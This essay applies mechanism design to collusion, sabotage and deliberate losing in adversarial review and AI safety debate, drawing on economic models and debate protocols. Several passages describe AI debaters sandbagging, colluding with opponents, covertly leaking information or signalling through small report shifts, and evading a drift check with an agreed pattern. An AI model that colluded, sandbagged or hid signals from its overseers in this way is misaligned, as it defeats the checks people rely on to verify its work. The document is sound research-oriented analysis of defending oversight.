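# Mechanism design against collusion and sabotage in adversarial review and debate

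## What deliberate losing and collusion are, and when they pay

In adversarial review, one party defends a claim, another looks for flaws in it, and a third decides whom to believe. Financial audits, the refereeing of scientific papers and cross-examination in court all work roughly this way. In a debate, two participants argue about a claim before a judge who knows less than they do and picks a winner. AI safety researchers took up debate because it might help people check the work of AI systems that they could not check alone. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes the basic version, in which two AI agents answer a question and argue, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the idea that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

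That may well hold when both opponents are trying to win, but it gives no protection when one sees the other's lie and lets it pass. Whether an opponent does this depends partly on the rules. Mechanism design is the part of economic theory concerned with choosing rules that get self-interested participants to do what the rule-maker wants.

### The setting

Suppose a company orders a program from a contractor, the proposer, who delivers it and claims that it is safe to install. A second contractor, the critic, examines the program and may point to a flaw. The proposer and the critic may be people, firms or AI systems. A manager at the company, the judge, accepts or rejects the delivery. She cannot read the whole program, but she can check a particular line once somebody shows it to her. The company, as the designer, writes the rules and pays the bills. Assume the program contains a serious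 flaw.

The company's rules form a mechanism, meaning that they are fixed in advance and determine payments, penalties and decisions based on what participants say and do. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by being honest and making a full effort. For agents that act as well as report, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, define this as honesty plus obedience, where the agent does best by truthfully reporting what it wants and can do, and then following the instruction it receives. The designer also has to rule out combinations of lying and disobeying. For example, a critic might pretend to be a mediocre reviewer, get an easy file as a result, and then not read it.

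Incentive compatibility covers one participant deviating while everyone else behaves honestly, so two participants who coordinate can get round it. A side contract is an agreement between participants, hidden from the designer, to coordinate their actions and share the gains. Here, the proposer would pay the critic to keep quiet. The agreement can be unspoken. As Chassang and Ortner explain in *Regulating Collusion* (2022), American courts in practice look for evidence that firms agreed, and above all that they communicated. Game theorists define collusion by conduct, in which firms keep prices high because each expects a reward for going along and a punishment for undercutting. This second definition suits review better, because two contractors who take turns as proposer and critic can learn to go easy on each other without communicating. Something similar seems to happen in sumo. In *Winning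 Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt found that wrestlers who had won a match they badly needed lost unusually often the next time they met the same opponent.

A participant who pays for silence usually does so because it has an outside stake, which is what it gains from the decision itself, apart from what the mechanism pays. If the manager accepts the program, the proposer sends its invoice and avoids weeks of repairs. The critic also has a stake if it hopes for work from the proposer. People who take no part in the contest may have one too. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) mentions the athlete's coach and the research engineer's manager, who care about the result and can influence the decision to cheat.

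*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) formalises this idea for AI debaters. A debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures how well it does at its official task, such as winning, Ψ measures some other effect of the exchange, and λ is the weight on that effect. Holland, Zhu and Xue are concerned with a debater that still wins but chooses, from the many arguments that would win, those that also increase Ψ, so the verdict can still be correct. They require the debater to perform acceptably at its task. If that requirement is dropped and λ is large, the same formula describes a debater that loses deliberately.

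Limited liability is an upper bound on what a participant can lose. A freelancer with 5,000 dollars in the bank cannot forfeit 50,000, whatever the contract says. A proposer with no money also cannot offer much of a bribe. For an AI system, this bound is hard to determine. Bergemann and colleagues assume in one example that the designer can raise an AI agent's rewards without limit and at no monetary cost. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can change a punished model slightly and redeploy it with a clean record. Where that works, the model's liability is close to zero.

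### Four failures

The simplest failure is a critic who stays silent. This can happen without a deal, because reading code is tedious and a critic who is paid the same either way may not bother. When there is a deal, it can be made before or after the critic looks for flaws. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) builds on the model of principal, supervisor and agent that goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), and distinguishes paying a supervisor beforehand not to look from agreeing to misrepresent what the supervisor has found. The distinction matters because a critic who found a flaw and hid it may have left notes, test results or a message, while a critic who never opened the file leaves no evidence except the lack of work.

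Deliberate losing is performing below one's ability in a contest in order to change its outcome. The critic in the example might raise a trivial complaint, defend it badly and concede, which looks more respectable than silence. Losing on purpose does not require the opponent's consent, since a contestant can profit from losing through a bet with a third party. In AI systems, deliberate underperformance on a test or task is usually called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the asymmetry that an agent can hide ability but cannot fake it. A strong performance therefore proves that the critic is able, but a critic that performs weakly may either lack ability or be hiding it.

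How much this hiding hurts the designer depends on which systems do it. In a stylised model by Bergemann and colleagues, a designer tests an AI system and then decides which actions to permit. If the more capable systems are also less biased, she can do as well as if she had known each system's ability and bias from the start. If they are more biased, testing gains her nothing and she can only offer every system the same permissions. The model reduces ability and bias to a single dimension, so its result is a warning that testing could fail this way, not an estimate of how often it does.

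In full collusion, a pair shares the gains from a false verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that debaters whose rewards are not zero-sum gain incentives to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. In the software example, the pair has such an incentive even if the company's payments are zero-sum, because the outside stake comes on top of them. A colluding critic will usually also stay silent or lose on purpose. These failures are worth distinguishing because a rule can stop one and leave another untouched. For example, a bounty for finding flaws may motivate a lazy critic but do nothing about a bribed one.

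Sabotage involves too much conflict, whereas collusion involves too little. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, defined sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of ..." (quoted in Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015, *Sabotage in Contests*). A critic who discredits a rival critic's correct finding commits sabotage. Playing badly on purpose is not sabotage, because it damages the player's own performance. Preston (2003), in *Cheating in Contests*, also treats sabotage and match fixing as different forms of cheating.

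### Sabotage when pay depends on rank

Lazear's subject was firms that pay by rank. The case for doing so is respectable: *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* shows that, for workers who do not mind risk, pay by rank leads to the same efficient allocation of resources as pay by output. But a worker can also rise in rank by pulling somebody else down. Chowdhury and Gürtler write the payoff of contestant i as

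π_i = w₂ + p_i(e, s) · Δw − c_i(e_i, s_i)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize and Δw is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. The probability of winning, p_i, depends on everybody's effort e and sabotage s, and c_i is the cost to the contestant of their own effort and sabotage, including any punishment and the trouble of hiding the sabotage. Because Δw multiplies p_i, a bigger prize for the winner makes both hard work and sabotage more attractive. Lazear concluded that where pay depends on relative comparisons, some compression of wages within the comparison group is efficient. The laboratory experiment in *Sabotage in Tournaments* fits the formula, with more effort and more sabotage at higher wage spreads. Participants also did less damage when the instructions called the destructive activity "sabotage", an effect the formula doesn't include.

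*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment that comes closer to review, because participants could sabotage each other through the reviews themselves. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour completing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes in the others' boxes and scored their quality. An experimenter did the same, and later a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result counted and graded everything again. In the basic treatment, students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. When only the experimenter's assessment determined pay, adding a 25-dollar bonus for the best worker raised output by about one envelope per student.

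When the students' assessments of each other also counted, they credited their rivals with about two quality-adjusted envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did. Output was about two and a half envelopes lower than in the ordinary tournament, and lower than with no bonus at all. Only 60 per cent of the students in this treatment had expected their rivals to report their work correctly, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lost effort to this distrust. The experiment was small, with forty students per treatment, and the task lasted only half an hour. The students also marked each other down by almost one envelope in the tournament where their marks had no effect on pay (a difference at the edge of statistical significance), so some of the hostility may simply come with competition. For the company with the flawed software, a large prize for the winning critic is an obvious way to prevent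 laziness, but if several critics compete for it and judge one another's findings, it also rewards them for marking down good work.

### When concealment pays

A short calculation helps to sort the remedies for collusion. It is a simplification made for illustration, and it treats the proposer and the critic as a pair with one purse. The pair gains B if the flawed program passes. With probability q an audit, a later and more thorough check by somebody outside the pair, finds the flaw; the pair then gains nothing and forfeits deposits D that it lodged beforehand. If the critic exposes the flaw instead, the pair receives a net payment N from the designer, which is the critic's reward minus whatever the proposer loses under the rules. Concealment pays when

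(1 − q)B − qD > N

Suppose B is 10, D is 40 and N is zero, in thousands of dollars. If the audit finds the flaw one time in ten, concealment earns 9 − 4 = 5 on average. If it finds the flaw one time in five, concealment earns 8 − 8 = 0, so the pair gains nothing by hiding the flaw. In general, the break-even detection probability is q = (B − N)/(B + D).

The calculation assumes that both parties know about the flaw, the manager never spots it unaided, the audit never flags a sound program as flawed, and everyone is risk-neutral and feels no guilt. Real values of B and q are also hard to obtain, so the inequality is more useful for comparing rules than for setting them.

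Payment rules act through N, so raising the critic's reward and the proposer's fine equally does not make collusion less profitable. Suppose that exposing the flaw earns the critic 6 and costs the proposer 6. A critic acting alone has good reason to expose it, but N is zero, as it is under any constant-sum reward. If the proposer takes the gain and carries the deposits, then at q = 0.1 it expects to earn 5 from concealment and lose 6 from exposure. It would therefore pay up to 11 for silence, and the critic would accept anything above 6. If the reward and the fine both rise to 20, the possible bribes range from 20 to 25, and the surplus to be shared is still 5. The surplus disappears only when the company adds 5 of its own money, which makes N equal to 5. A pair might then find it worthwhile to plant flaws and collect the money.

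Rules on verification act through q, the chance of finding the flaw, and D, the deposit, and raising one can make up for lowering the other. With deposits of 90, finding the flaw one time in ten is enough. With deposits of 10, the audit has to find it half the time, and with no deposits, every time. Limited liability caps D and therefore sets a minimum amount of auditing. That minimum also depends on the audit's quality, since an audit that misses half of all flaws has to cover 40 per cent of programs to bring q to 0.2.

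Antitrust law suggests how small D can get in practice. Cartel members in the United States in principle owe three times the damage they caused. Chassang and Ortner cite the legal scholar Robert Lande, who argues that they effectively pay roughly the original damage, valued at the time of the offence, because losses are hard to measure and the cartel pays no interest on old ones. A cartel that only gives back its gains when caught has a D of about zero, so it profits at any detection rate below one.

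All this assumes that the pair can strike a deal and rely on it. Rules for assigning critics make that harder. Suppose the proposer is assigned a critic it has never met, one critic in five would take a bribe, and the others would report the offer, which costs the proposer 2. If successful collusion yields a surplus of 5, the expected value to the pair of attempting it is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Even a critic who accepts the bribe may expose the flaw anyway, and no court will enforce the deal.

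Colluders cannot enforce their deal in court, so they usually rely on the prospect of meeting again. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make collusion easy, including a small set of actors who deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish a defector. Most of the human defences they catalogue fit clearly into the calculation. Fines raise D, audits and statistical screening raise q, and rewards for whistleblowers raise N. Sealed bids and staff rotation act on the deal itself by making a partner harder to monitor or keep. Retention rules, which use results to decide who stays in the pool, can either discourage or encourage collusion, because a critic who expects to review for years has more to lose from discovery but also more time to return a favour.

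## Paying the winner of a debate

The basic version of debate rewards only the winner. If the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, their rewards always add up to 1. A game whose rewards always add up to the same number is called constant-sum, and usually zero-sum if that number is zero. The difference doesn't affect how anyone plays, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's best move.

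*AI safety via debate* gives an example of what such a contest can achieve. Alice states how many primes there are below a large number, say a million. The judge has no time to count them, but she can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in the same way, Bob points again, and after about twenty splits a single number remains, which the judge tests. Alice therefore does best to give the true count at the start, because Bob then has no error to point to.

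The paper generalises this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who checks one proposed answer without a debate can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the judge, the judge can handle the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

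If Bob picks even one half that Alice counted correctly, only true claims remain and she wins. The judge cannot tell whether he made a mistake or lost on purpose. The payment rule keeps him honest because their total pay is fixed. He gives up 1 by losing and Alice gains only 1, so she cannot offer him a bribe that leaves them both better off.

### What the two debaters care about besides pay

In the software example, the proposer's outside stake comes on top of these payments, so the pair has something to share after all.

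Effort has a similar effect, even without an outside stake. Suppose that making a serious attempt lowers a debater's payoff by 0.2. If both debaters try seriously, each wins half the time and averages 0.3. If both coast, each still wins half the time but averages 0.5. Each would prefer to work hard while the other coasts, so mutual coasting is fragile, but two debaters who meet often may settle into it.

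Opponents whose payoffs are exactly opposed can also agree to the same action if their beliefs differ. For example, the proposer may think that a confusing chart will win the judge over, while the critic thinks it will put her off, so both are happy to show it to her.

### When both sides can lose

If both sides lose whenever the judge is too confused to choose, a critic can have a reason to keep quiet about a fatal flaw. A designer might adopt this rule to discourage muddled debates, and it seems fair because both sides had the chance to be clear. Suppose a critic with a 50 per cent chance of winning notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Raising it leaves the judge too confused to decide in 10 per cent of debates, and lifts the critic's chance of winning the rest to 55 per cent. The critic's overall chance of winning falls to 49.5 per cent, so the critic does better by staying silent.

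If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win to each side, raising the flaw earns the critic 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. Silence earns 0.5, so the critic speaks up. If both sides lose when there is confusion, raising the flaw earns only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the critic keeps a fatal flaw to itself, even though nobody has bribed it and it has no outside stake. This happens because the pair's joint pay is 1 if the critic stays silent but averages 0.9 if it speaks.

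More generally, let w be the critic's chance of winning if it says nothing, g the gain from raising the flaw and c the chance of confusion. Under the both-lose rule, the critic speaks only if

(1 − c)(w + g) > w

With c at 0.1, a critic at even odds would reveal a flaw only if doing so raised its chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points, and a critic that already has an 80 per cent chance would require 8.9. The draw rule lowers the second threshold to 3.3 points but doesn't remove it, because confusion helps whoever is behind.

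Rewarding both debaters when both give good answers creates the same kind of problem, because each has a reason not to lower the judge's opinion of the other.

### Why pay advocates at all

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole make the economic case against hiring one investigator to present both sides instead of staging a contest. They assume that the designer can tie pay to the decision, which everyone sees, but not to the work of gathering evidence. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides is then paid the same as if he had found nothing, because the two findings cancel and lead to the same decision.

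In a simplified example, a company can pay one investigator or two opposing advocates to look for evidence about a program. Searching either side costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. The company accepts the program if it has evidence only in favour, rejects it if it has evidence only against, and otherwise postpones the decision. A single investigator who receives a bonus for a clear decision earns it with probability 0.3 if he searches one side and 0.42 if he searches both. The second search adds only 0.12, so the bonus has to be at least 8.3 to cover its cost, and the company spends 3.5 on average. If two advocates each receive a bonus for a decision in their own favour, each bonus only has to be 4.8, and the company spends 2 on average, exactly the cost of the searches. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus for a clear decision would get the single investigator to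 search both sides.

Advocates will hide evidence that hurts their own side, and the scheme relies on the opponent to find it. The scheme also has the weakness of the both-lose rule. When both advocates find evidence, neither earns anything, so they would do better if one of them hid its evidence and took a share of the other's bonus.

The company can make the total constant by paying each advocate half a bonus when it postpones. Finding evidence then raises an advocate's pay by half a bonus, whatever the other finds. The bonus has to rise to 6.7 to make searching worthwhile, and the company pays that amount every time instead of 2 on average. It could recover the difference by charging each advocate an entry fee of 2.3, if they have the money. Where limited liability rules out such fees, protecting against this kind of deal more than triples the company's cost.

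### When the truthful answer wins

Even debaters who want only to win may not lead the judge to the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies this in a deliberately simple model. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function of them. Both debaters know the whole list. They commit to answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. Lying about a feature makes no sense, because the judge could check it. She updates her beliefs correctly on each feature, but she does not ask why a debater chose to reveal that one. If her final estimate is f̂, debater 1 receives

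|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the negative of this. It pays to be close to the judge's estimate and to have an opponent who is far from it.

If the answer depends on at most N features, debaters who play optimally give the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With N + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed, and the error can reach its maximum in the worst case and, for some questions, half the maximum on average.

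Debate works badly on some questions that resemble real disputes. If a program is safe only when all ten of its components work, the proposer has to demonstrate all ten, while the critic only needs to talk about something else. On other questions, the last unrevealed fact can always reverse the answer, so the judge either learns nothing until the end or swings confidently from one side to the other. A debater can also stall by raising alarming facts that have innocent explanations, each of which takes the honest side a round to give. Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence that add up. The judge then errs only to the extent that one side had more left to say than the other when time ran out.

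The model also suggests an easy test, which is to reverse the speaking order and see whether the payoffs change. If they change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But the test can miss collusion. In the model, the advantage of speaking second equals the distance between the two answers, so it is zero when both debaters give the same false answer. The guarantee for short questions has a similar limit, because it requires at least one debater who is willing to reveal everything.

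### Designing the judge's rule

A judge with little time can learn more from a debate if she chooses a good rule for picking the winner. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) assumes that the judge can verify any argument and commits publicly to a rule in advance, and that each debater wants only to win. In the paper's example, a politician hears two economists debate the minimum wage. One has 32 historical precedents for his side and the other has 8, but she doesn't know which economist has more, and she can check only four from each. Both can easily produce four, so she learns nothing from seeing them do it.

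The solution is for the politician to publish a random ranking of the possible submissions and declare that the higher-ranked submission wins. If each economist submitted a single precedent, she would choose wrongly 20 per cent of the time, because the economist with fewer precedents has 8 of the 40 and is that likely to hold the top-ranked one. If she instead ranks every possible set of four precedents, one economist can choose among 35,960 sets and the other among only 70, so the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 0.2 per cent.

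When the economists also know each other's precedents, a more elaborate rule works even better. The politician randomly highlights a small fraction of the sets, and a highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. If both economists submit highlighted sets, she looks up the winner in a table she filled in at random beforehand. The economist with more precedents can usually find a set that beats any his opponent can submit, and Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician then chooses correctly at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

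These rules work well when the right side has many more arguments than the wrong one. In general, even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The rules also depend heavily on both sides wanting to win. An economist who would rather lose can submit a low-ranked set of four good precedents, and the politician will conclude that the economist had few to choose from.

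### Betting against an estimate

A debater who wants to win sometimes knows that the opponent is lying but cannot show where. Alice might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but finding them could take longer than he has. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

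Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They then break that subclaim down in the same way, until they reach claims that a human can judge directly. Alice's reward in each round is

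r_k = a(v − p) / ρᵏ

and Bob receives −r_k. Here p is Bob's probability, and a is 1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Human judgement settles v in the last round, and Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims settle it before that. The round number k counts down to zero, so later rounds pay more.

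Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. Leaving out the factor ρᵏ, she gains 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If 70 per cent is right, her average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so she cannot expect to gain by challenging an accurate estimate. This also deals with obfuscation. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true and say that they are not all true, so Alice cannot find an estimate that is far off.

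The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as it can. If Alice commits first, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the guarantee. This requires that Alice know the answers to her own subclaims and that her argument be stable, meaning that an error of a given size in the subclaims changes the conclusion by at most ρ times as much. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps to hold has a ρ of 100. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even if she is right, which is the safer mistake. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong as a result.

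The conditions are strict. With ρ at 4, an argument three levels deep and ε at 0.01, the theorem guarantees that more than 95 per cent of answers are correct only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. The theorem also assumes that both debaters care only about these rewards. In the same example, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256, on a scale where the last round pays up to 1, so a modest outside stake could outweigh it.

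Collusion would also cost little. Suppose Bob declares a false claim certain, does the same for all the subclaims beneath it, and Alice accepts every estimate. The only payment is then a small opening reward, here 1/256, to Alice for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. The human judgement in the last round may contradict them both, but no payment depends on it because Alice has not bet on it.

### Choosing among winning arguments

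Holland and colleagues study a debater that wins but also pursues a second aim. They call winning its task objective and the second aim its latent objective. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case in several ways, and it picks the evidence that points to neglected maintenance. All of its statements may be true, and the judge reaches the right verdict.

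Holland and colleagues analyse this in a form of debate where one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. Both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can use this tolerance by shifting every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the answer to some hidden yes-or-no question. Each shift disappears in the noise, but together they reveal the answer. The latent objective here is the number of bits that the transcript reveals about the hidden question. Over T reports it is at least proportional to

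h · min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the judge's initial uncertainty about that question. The debater's chance of winning stays within about one and a half percentage points of its honest level as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. Larger shifts reveal more but make a successful challenge more likely.

This trade-off is a mathematical result about an idealised protocol, and Holland and colleagues did not test it on language models. The leak appears to be slow. Since d is at least 150 in their protocol, a shift within the safe limit is smaller than 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million reports. People and language models have far more freedom in choosing what to say, so the bridge example may be the more realistic worry. Debaters with such freedom could also use it to signal to each other.

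As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent drift across a window of W reports, which catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. A window of 256 reports, for example, catches shifts of 1/(16d) or more. With this check, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one that shifts its reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1 per cent of the time. But the check measures the average deviation, so a debater that shifted its reports up and down in an agreed pattern could escape it.

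### Paying debaters to cooperate

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that competition itself is the problem, because debaters who want to win will mislead the judge. They also argue that debaters who want to agree will drop useful objections. In their alternative, ColMAD, they ask each debater to supply what the other has missed and to concede correct points.

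The test was to find mistakes in the answers that GPT-4, an older language model, gave on maths problems, fact-checking and deciding whether a question has an answer. The score, called F2, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, ColMAD scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. In a single run that paired GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-R1, competitive debate scored 25 and ColMAD 82. Transcripts of the competitive debates contained more invented evidence and more overconfident claims. Changing the judge moved ColMAD's average score by 0.03 points, compared with almost 23 for competitive debate.

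The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may have other causes. ColMAD also checks quotations against the text and asks debaters to check their own claims. It skips the debate when the two models agree at the start, whereas the competitive version makes one of them argue for an answer that neither gave. Skipping those debates improved the competitive version but did not close the gap.

ColMAD's lead over other methods was also much smaller. It beat debate aimed at consensus by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It beat the better model working alone by 2.1 and 2.6 points for the two pairs of similarly capable models, but did about 1.5 points worse than the better model for one unequal pair.

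The theory in the paper is less convincing than the experiments. Chen and colleagues prove that competition does not guarantee any improvement, because the judge may ignore the debaters, who then have no reason to say anything informative. This is the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, and they compare it with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. They also assume that collaborating debaters want to give the judge as much information about the true answer as possible, so nobody has a motive to collude. The experiments in the main text include no debater with an outside stake. The debaters got their goals from instructions, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a designer has to create those goals through payment.

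A designer who wants to pay debaters for cooperating does not know the true answer, so she has to base the payment on something else she can measure. She could pay both whenever the judge finds the exchange helpful. In the software example, the proposer and the critic would then earn the same whether they repaired the flaw or concealed it convincingly, so the payment would not discourage concealment.

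She could instead pay the pair a bonus S that they lose if a later audit proves the verdict wrong. With the symbols from the earlier calculation (B for the gain from a false verdict, D for the deposits and q for the chance that the audit finds the flaw), concealment then pays when

(1 − q)B − qD > qS

The bonus works like an extra deposit. With B at 10, D at 40 and q at 0.1, it must reach 50 before concealment is no longer profitable. Unlike a deposit, the bonus costs the company 50 for every honest review, but it also works with participants who have no money to deposit.

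Shared pay also makes a corrupt deal easier to keep. Under the constant-sum rule with a reward of 6, a critic who has taken a bribe can still expose the flaw and collect the 6, so the proposer has reason to distrust it. If the two split a shared bonus of 50, the critic gains only 2.5 by breaking the deal, because doing so removes a 10 per cent risk of losing its 25. This objection does not apply to the rest of ColMAD, since a designer can check quotations and ask debaters to audit their own claims while still paying only the winner.

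## Contracts that make side deals unprofitable

A designer who cannot rely on the proposer and the critic to oppose each other can try paying the critic more for reporting a flaw than the proposer would pay for silence. The economic theory of collusion shows how much this costs and when a cheaper method is enough.

### The price of an honest report

The standard model has a principal who sets the rules, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who reports on it. In the software example, these are the company, the proposer and the critic. Tirole imagines an engineer who samples the pieces that a worker makes and reports how many are faulty to an employer, who sees only that the pieces arrive. If the engineer is honest, the employer can pay him a flat salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and dock the worker's pay for faults. But if the worker can bribe the engineer, the two will report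 whatever number brings in the most pay and split it. They will report few faults if pay falls with faults, and if pay rises with faults, the worker has a reason to make bad pieces. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless, however much the employer spends.

The company is better off than this employer, because a critic who reports a flaw has to point to a line of code. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, assume evidence of this kind, which a supervisor can hide but cannot invent. In their model, the supervisor is a regulatory agency that sometimes learns that a firm could produce cheaply, and the principal is Congress, which depends on the agency for that information.

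Suppose the critic has evidence of a flaw, and let T be what the proposer loses if the critic reports it. The proposer will spend up to T on silence. Secret payments lose some of their value on the way, because both sides risk prosecution and the critic may have to accept dinners when it would rather have cash. Say that it costs the proposer 1 + λ dollars to give the critic a benefit worth one dollar. The largest possible bribe is then worth T/(1 + λ) to the critic, so the reward r for reporting must satisfy

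r ≥ T/(1 + λ)

In the earlier calculation, concealing the flaw was worth an average of $5,000 to the proposer and exposure brought a fine of $6,000, so T is $11,000. If no money is lost in secret payments (λ = 0), the critic's reward has to be $11,000. If λ is 0.25, a reward of $8,800 is enough.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) points out that a heavier punishment for the agent raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If the fine rises from 6 to 20, T rises from 11 to 25 and the necessary reward from 8.8 to 20. However, the company also collects the fine, so its net cost per reported flaw falls from 2.8 to zero. Raising the fine and the reward together achieved nothing in the earlier calculation, but it helps here because a fifth of every bribe is wasted, so larger bribes waste more. A poor proposer cannot pay so large a fine, though it cannot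 pay a large bribe in cash either.

The designer has to guess λ, which is difficult because corrupt payments are rarely obvious. Laffont and Tirole's examples include future jobs with the regulated firm, friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and the firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. They quote a former assistant secretary of defense's warning that an officer who is too strict with a contractor may spoil his chances of a second career in the industry. Such a job offer costs the contractor little and is hard to prosecute. If the company sets the reward at 8.8 because it assumes that λ is 0.25, but λ is really 0.1, the bribe is worth 10 to the critic and the reward is too small to outweigh it.

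### Making silence worth less

Laffont and Tirole put more weight on shrinking T than on raising r. In their model, the firm gains from the agency's silence because it can pass for a less efficient firm. Suppose a firm can do a job for 80 when Congress thinks the cost may be 100. If Congress pays a fixed price of 100, the firm makes 20 by hiding the truth. If Congress pays 50 plus half of the firm's costs, the firm receives 90 and makes 10, so it has half as much to spend on a bribe. But the firm then keeps only half of every dollar it saves, so it tries less hard to cut costs. Congress accepts some of this waste in the model because the smaller bribe makes it cheaper to keep the agency honest.

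The company could reduce the proposer's stake by contributing cash to repairs, but it would spend more than it saves, because a contribution of 4 lowers T by 4 and the critic's reward by only 3.2. An extended deadline may be better value if it costs the company less than it is worth to the proposer.

Adding another interested party may not help. In a second version of the model, local residents suffer from the firm's pollution and benefit when Congress is poorly informed, because Congress then has the firm produce less. The agency could now be offered a bribe whether the firm is efficient or not, by a different group in each case, and Congress has to outbid both. The firm earns higher profits when the residents are better organised. Consumers want high output, and so want the truth reported, but they have no influence in the model because the agency already has a reason to report it. By the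 same logic, a company that invites a third contractor into the review should ask what that contractor gains if the critic says nothing.

### Who pays for the reward

The reward may cost the company nothing on average. If one program in five has a flaw and the critic always finds it, a reward of 8.8 averages 1.76 per program, so the company can cut the critic's fixed fee by that amount. A risk-neutral critic will accept this. *Risk averse supervisors and the efficiency of collusion* starts from two of Tirole's results, that deterring collusion is costless when the supervisor is risk-neutral and impossible when the supervisor is infinitely risk-averse. Between these extremes, the company has to pay the critic extra for accepting an uncertain income.

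Cutting the critic's fixed fee recovers the reward only if the critic signs before it knows whether the program has a flaw. In the main version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency already knows what it has found when Congress offers the contract, so Congress cannot recover the reward this way. The method also fails when the fixed fee is already close to zero, because there is little left to cut.

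### The collusion-proofness principle

Under certain conditions, a designer can't do better by allowing a few bribes than by preventing them all. Suppose the company's rules lead to a deal in which the proposer spends 10 on a bribe worth 8 to the critic, and the flawed program passes. The company could write this deal into its own rules. The critic would report the flaw, the program would still pass, the proposer would pay the company 10 and the company would pay the critic 8. Both contractors would be as well off as with the bribe, and they would have no further deal to make because they had already chosen the best one open to them. The company would keep the 2 that the bribe would have wasted, and it would also know about the flaw.

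According to the collusion-proofness principle, a designer who can achieve an outcome with rules that lead to side contracts can also achieve it with collusion-proof rules. Rules are collusion-proof if no feasible side contract makes its parties better off. The designer can therefore search among collusion-proof rules alone, which makes the mathematics much easier. But even the best of these rules may not be good. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the best ones still leave society worse off than if nobody could collude.

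The argument assumes that the company can keep its word even when that means passing a program it knows to be flawed. It must also be able to move money as cheaply as the colluders can. This second condition can fail for governments, because taxes distort the economy. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates that raising a dollar of public money in the United States imposes an extra cost of about 30 cents. If an interest group could pay the agency at a lower extra cost than that, it might be cheaper for society to allow the payment. Finally, the company must know which deals the contractors could make.

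### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

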